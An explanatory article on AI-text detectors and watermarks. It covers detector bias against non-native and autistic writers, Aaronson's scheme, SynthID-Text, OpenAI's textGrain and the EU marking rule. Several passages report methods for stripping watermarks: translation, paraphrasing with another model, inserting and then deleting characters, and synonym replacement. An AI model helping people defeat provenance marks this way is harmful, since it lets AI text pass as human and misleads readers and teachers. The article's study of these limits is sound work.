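The best-known evidence that detectors misjudge some groups' writing more often than others' is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. It showed that several detectors, including OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, were more likely to flag texts by non-native writers of English, according to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). Both these texts and AI writing often have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict their words. OpenAI later reported signs of the same problem in its own classifier.

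Turnitin disputed the finding for its own detector in October 2023. It reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin sells the detector, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. On the other side, Nakajima and Mizuno cite 2026 work by Park and colleagues in which false positive rates for non-native academic writing shifted after professional editing. The large tests of commercial detectors do little to settle the matter, since Jabarian and Imas, for instance, broke down false positives by genre but not by the writer's first language.

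Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector flags autistic people's writing more often than other people's. Autistic students and academics had reported false accusations, and some suspected that their formal or formulaic style was the cause. The researchers collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories. The old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut all posts to 300 words, it flagged 1.7% and 1.2%. Both differences were statistically significant after adjustment for features such as sentence length.

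The grouping is rough, because the researchers could not verify who was autistic, and some of the later posts may have been AI-written. Misclassified authors would tend to blur a real difference, so the true gap could be larger. Low perplexity does not explain it, since the posts from the autism forums scored about the same as the others or slightly higher. The detector is also from 2019, and the result cannot be carried over to Pangram, GPTZero or any other current product. (Its low flag rates are also hard to reconcile with Jabarian and Imas's report that a similar RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of human passages. One team may have read the score in the wrong direction.)

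A detector can have a low overall false positive rate but a high one for a small group, because that group's essays are only a small share of the total. Suppose a university checks 10,000 human-written essays, 1,000 of them by second-language writers. If the detector wrongly flags 82 of the second-language essays (8.2%) and 18 of the other 9,000 (0.2%), its overall false positive rate is 1%, but a second-language writer's essay is 41 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one of the others.

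The theoretical bound shows how such a gap can arise, because it applies to each group's writing separately. A group whose style is closer to AI text has a smaller total variation distance (TV) from it. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and a group's writing has a TV of 0.8 from them, the detector must wrongly flag at least 17% of that group's essays (97 minus 80) at the same threshold, however rarely it flags everyone else's.

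Testing more texts will not reveal a higher false positive rate for one group of writers unless the tester also records who wrote them. If a group had written only 50 of the 5,000 human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram could have correctly classified all 50 as human and still have had a false positive rate of several per cent for that group. A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay submitted. At a false positive rate of 8.2%, a student who submits 20 essays has about an 82% chance of at least one false flag, if each essay's result is independent. At 0.2%, the chance is about 4%.

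## Marking text at the source: watermarks and provenance

When OpenAI withdrew the classifier, it said it was researching provenance techniques for text. These techniques put evidence of origin into or alongside content as a model produces it.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company puts into its model's word choices. A detector with the company's secret key can test a text for the pattern. Pangram and similar tools estimate whether a text resembles AI writing in general, but a detector for OpenAI's watermark should find nothing in an essay from Google's Gemini, even if the essay reads like AI writing.

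Signed metadata acts as a label attached to a file. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The label records which tool made or edited the file and when, and is digitally signed by whoever vouches for the record. A valid signature is very unlikely to arise by chance, so false positives are a minor worry, but the label is easy to remove. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, uploads, file conversions and screenshots can all remove it, so the company also watermarks its images. PDFs exported from OpenAI's tools can carry Content Credentials, but a student who copies an answer from a chat window gets the text without them.

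### Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed a text watermark while working at OpenAI. Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on it with him, and both co-wrote the classifier's launch post. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper about Meta's watermark, describes how Aaronson's watermark works.

A language model normally gives each possible next token a probability p and draws one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, the secret key and the last few tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p).

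Suppose the model has written "The weather today is" and can continue with "warm" (p = 0.7) or "cold" (p = 0.3). If the key gives "warm" r = 0.5 and "cold" r = 0.8, the scores are

- warm: 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37
- cold: 0.8^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48

and the model writes "cold", the less likely word.

Over many contexts, "warm" still wins 70% of the time. Its score falls below any value x with probability x^0.7, and the score of "cold" does so with probability x^0.3. The chance that "warm" comes out ahead is therefore

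∫₀¹ 0.7x^(−0.3) · x^0.3 dx = 0.7

The same cancellation works for any number of candidates. A reader who sees one answer cannot tell that the key determined the word choices, because each word is exactly as probable as it would have been without the watermark.

To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high r, so the total is higher. In the example, "cold" adds ln 5, or 1.61, while "warm" would have added only 0.69.

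The total rises more when the model had more choice of tokens. If only one token was possible, the key had no effect and the average score for that token stays at 1. With two equally likely tokens it is 1.5, and with four it is about 2.1. For 200 tokens of unmarked text, the total averages 200, and only 1% of such texts score above about 234. A marked text of the same length in which every token was an even choice between two would average 300 and be easy to detect. If only one token in ten offered such a choice, the total would average 210, and the detector would miss most of these texts. Longer texts are easier to detect because the excess grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

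This arithmetic lets OpenAI choose a watermark's false positive rate in advance by setting the threshold, which is a large advantage over the classifier. OpenAI had to measure the classifier's rate on sample texts, and the 9% it found applied only to texts like those. A watermark's values of r come from the key, so an unmarked essay by a second-language writer has the same chance of a false flag as anyone else's. Repetition must be handled carefully because a repeated phrase produces the same scores again, so Sander and colleagues' detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

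The scheme's main drawback is that it makes output less varied. With a fixed key, the same context always leads to the same token, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer.

### Why OpenAI held it back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure means little without a false positive rate and a measure of how much the text had been edited.

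Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the Journal's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023, when the classifier was still online. In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison concluded that watermarking put a company at a disadvantage and achieved little, since a determined cheat could switch to an unmarked model. He is right about determined cheats, but many students use the best-known product with its default settings.

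OpenAI gave its own reasons for not releasing its text watermark on 4 August 2024, in an update to an earlier post. It called the watermark highly accurate, even against local changes such as paraphrasing. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* quotes the update as saying that the watermark was "trivial" to get around by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then deleting the characters. The last method works against any watermark whose numbers depend on the preceding tokens, because deleting the characters changes those tokens and the detector then computes different numbers.

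OpenAI also worried that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags across a large number of texts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024).

The last reason, quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been*, was that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. A watermark would correctly flag someone who had used ChatGPT to fix their grammar, unlike the classifier, which could wrongly flag second-language writers who had never used it. In the same update, OpenAI called metadata a promising alternative for text, but metadata did not solve the copying problem.

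Google has marked Gemini's output since 2024 with SynthID-Text, the first text watermark in large-scale use, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) describe in *Watermarks Without Verification*. At each step, the model draws several candidate tokens, a key assigns them numbers, and a knockout tournament in which higher numbers win selects one. Google compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly twenty million live responses and found no difference in what users preferred. Nobody outside Google has repeated that test, but the deployment shows that a large company could use a watermark before the law required one.

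### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make sure others can detect it as AI-generated. By then, about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the European Commission's voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The code accepts watermarking as one method and commits signatories to provide a means of detection. It exempts code snippets and outputs shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

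The duty weakens the commercial argument against watermarks, at least in Europe, because OpenAI's main rivals there must also mark their text.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in August that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text by default, using a version of SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn this off. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the watermarking applies worldwide. Anthropic also plans to add it to earlier models, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

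Many users objected, mostly because they expected the watermark to make Claude's code worse. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a tool that supposedly removed the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, though there was no published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection was close to chance. These results support the exemption for code, but Anthropic's own system remains untested because outsiders cannot see its settings or compare Claude's answers with and without the mark.

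### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, more than three years after it withdrew the classifier. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company marks text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU, but API customers can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world.

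The design addresses the lack of variety in Aaronson's scheme. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 樊 (Fan, 2026) interviewed Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report, who gave a simplified example. A model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its 50% chance. Under any single key the odds are uneven, but the model still chooses at random each time, so it can answer the same prompt differently.

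OpenAI controls the strength of the mark by limiting how much entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a choice, it uses up. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88, so the key in Li's example uses up 12% of the entropy, while Aaronson's scheme uses up all of it.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the procedure for each token:

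1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random-looking numbers, one row for each block and a fixed number of columns.
2. The system spreads the model's probabilities over the table, putting as much as it can on cells with high numbers. Each block must keep its original total, each column must get an equal share, and the key must not use up more entropy than the budget allows.
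3. The key selects a column. The model draws a block at random with that column's probabilities, then draws a token from the block in the original proportions.

To check a text, the detector rebuilds the tables, looks up the number for each token's block, converts it to a value Y between 0 and 1, and adds up ln(1/(1−Y)) across the tokens. As in Aaronson's scheme, unmarked text averages 1 per token.

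Detection is harder as a result. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a long text of n tokens in which the watermark survives editing in a share n^(−p) of the tokens, and the chance of any token other than the most likely one is about n^(−q). As n grows, Aaronson's watermark can be reliably detected if 2p + q < 1. With a fixed number of columns, textGrain needs 2p + 2q < 1, a stricter condition whenever q is above zero. Predictable wording therefore weakens detection of textGrain more, and Aaronson's watermark would be detectable in some edited texts where OpenAI's would not. The entropy budget alone does not explain this difference, because the two researchers constructed another scheme with the same budget that stays detectable where textGrain does not.

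OpenAI set a target false positive rate of 1% for its published tests. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where wording can vary less.

Editing does much more damage than the share of changed words suggests. Fan gives the results for 400-token texts after synonym replacement:

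| Words replaced | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Each token's numbers depend on the tokens before it, so replacing one token also spoils the scores of the tokens just after it. If the numbers depended on the previous three tokens, a token's score would survive only if that token and the three before it were unchanged. With a quarter of the tokens replaced at random, about 32% of the scores would survive (0.75⁴).

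Detection also varies by language. OpenAI wrote 500 English prompts, translated them into the EU's other 23 official languages and measured detection in all 24. The rates ran from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish, again at 1% false positives. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages below 60%. English, one of the 24, also scored no higher than 69%, well below the figures for psychology, which are close to a best case.

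Sander and colleagues at Meta got higher detection rates with their own implementation of textGrain on a different model. When textGrain's answers were as varied as its rivals', it caught 89% of 200-token answers with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detection rate dropped to 67% when they used a common speed-up in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model replaces those it rejects. OpenAI's method for this case raised the rate to 84% but slowed generation by about 5%. The researchers were promoting a competing watermark, but their results show how much detection depends on the way a company runs its model.

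### Comparison with the classifier

In the earlier example of a school with 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by an AI, OpenAI's 2023 classifier would have flagged 52 of the AI essays and 72 of the students' own. If all 200 AI essays carried the watermark, a detector that caught 80% of watermarked essays and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would flag 160 AI essays and 8 human ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct.

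The classifier's 26% and the watermark detector's 80% are not directly comparable, because the 26% came from texts by many models, while the 80% covers only text that OpenAI has marked. If half the AI essays came from unmarked models, or from ChatGPT outside the EU, the detector would find the mark in only 80 essays. If students instead replaced a quarter of the words in every AI essay, a 17% detection rate would leave 34 correct flags. There would still be 8 false flags in both cases, so a flag would remain fairly strong evidence of AI use, but a clean result would be very weak evidence that a student wrote the essay. However, a full essay runs well past 200 tokens, so the detection rate for unedited essays should be higher than 80%.

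Even a correct flag does not show whether a student cheated. OpenAI warns that the detector does not measure how much of a text its tools wrote or changed. ChatGPT might have written the whole essay or reworded the student's own draft. If it returned most of the draft unchanged, the watermark might be too weak to detect, because copying leaves the model few choices of wording.

Schools cannot currently use OpenAI's textGrain detector, whereas anyone with an OpenAI account could use the classifier in 2023. OpenAI offers the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". It considers applications from institutions that study text provenance or detection, and the programme does not cover other uses. OpenAI does let the public check images, audio and PDFs.

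The restriction protects students from accusations by teachers who trust a flag too much, as some probably did in 2023. It also makes it harder for cheats to keep editing a text until it is no longer flagged. But people who receive AI text don't benefit from a watermark they cannot detect, and most outsiders cannot check OpenAI's error rates. Anthropic has promised a public detection service for Claude's watermark. Meta's design allows a compromise in which the company publishes one of two keys, so that anyone can run a weaker test, and keeps the other for full checks. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson, who has since left OpenAI, said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.
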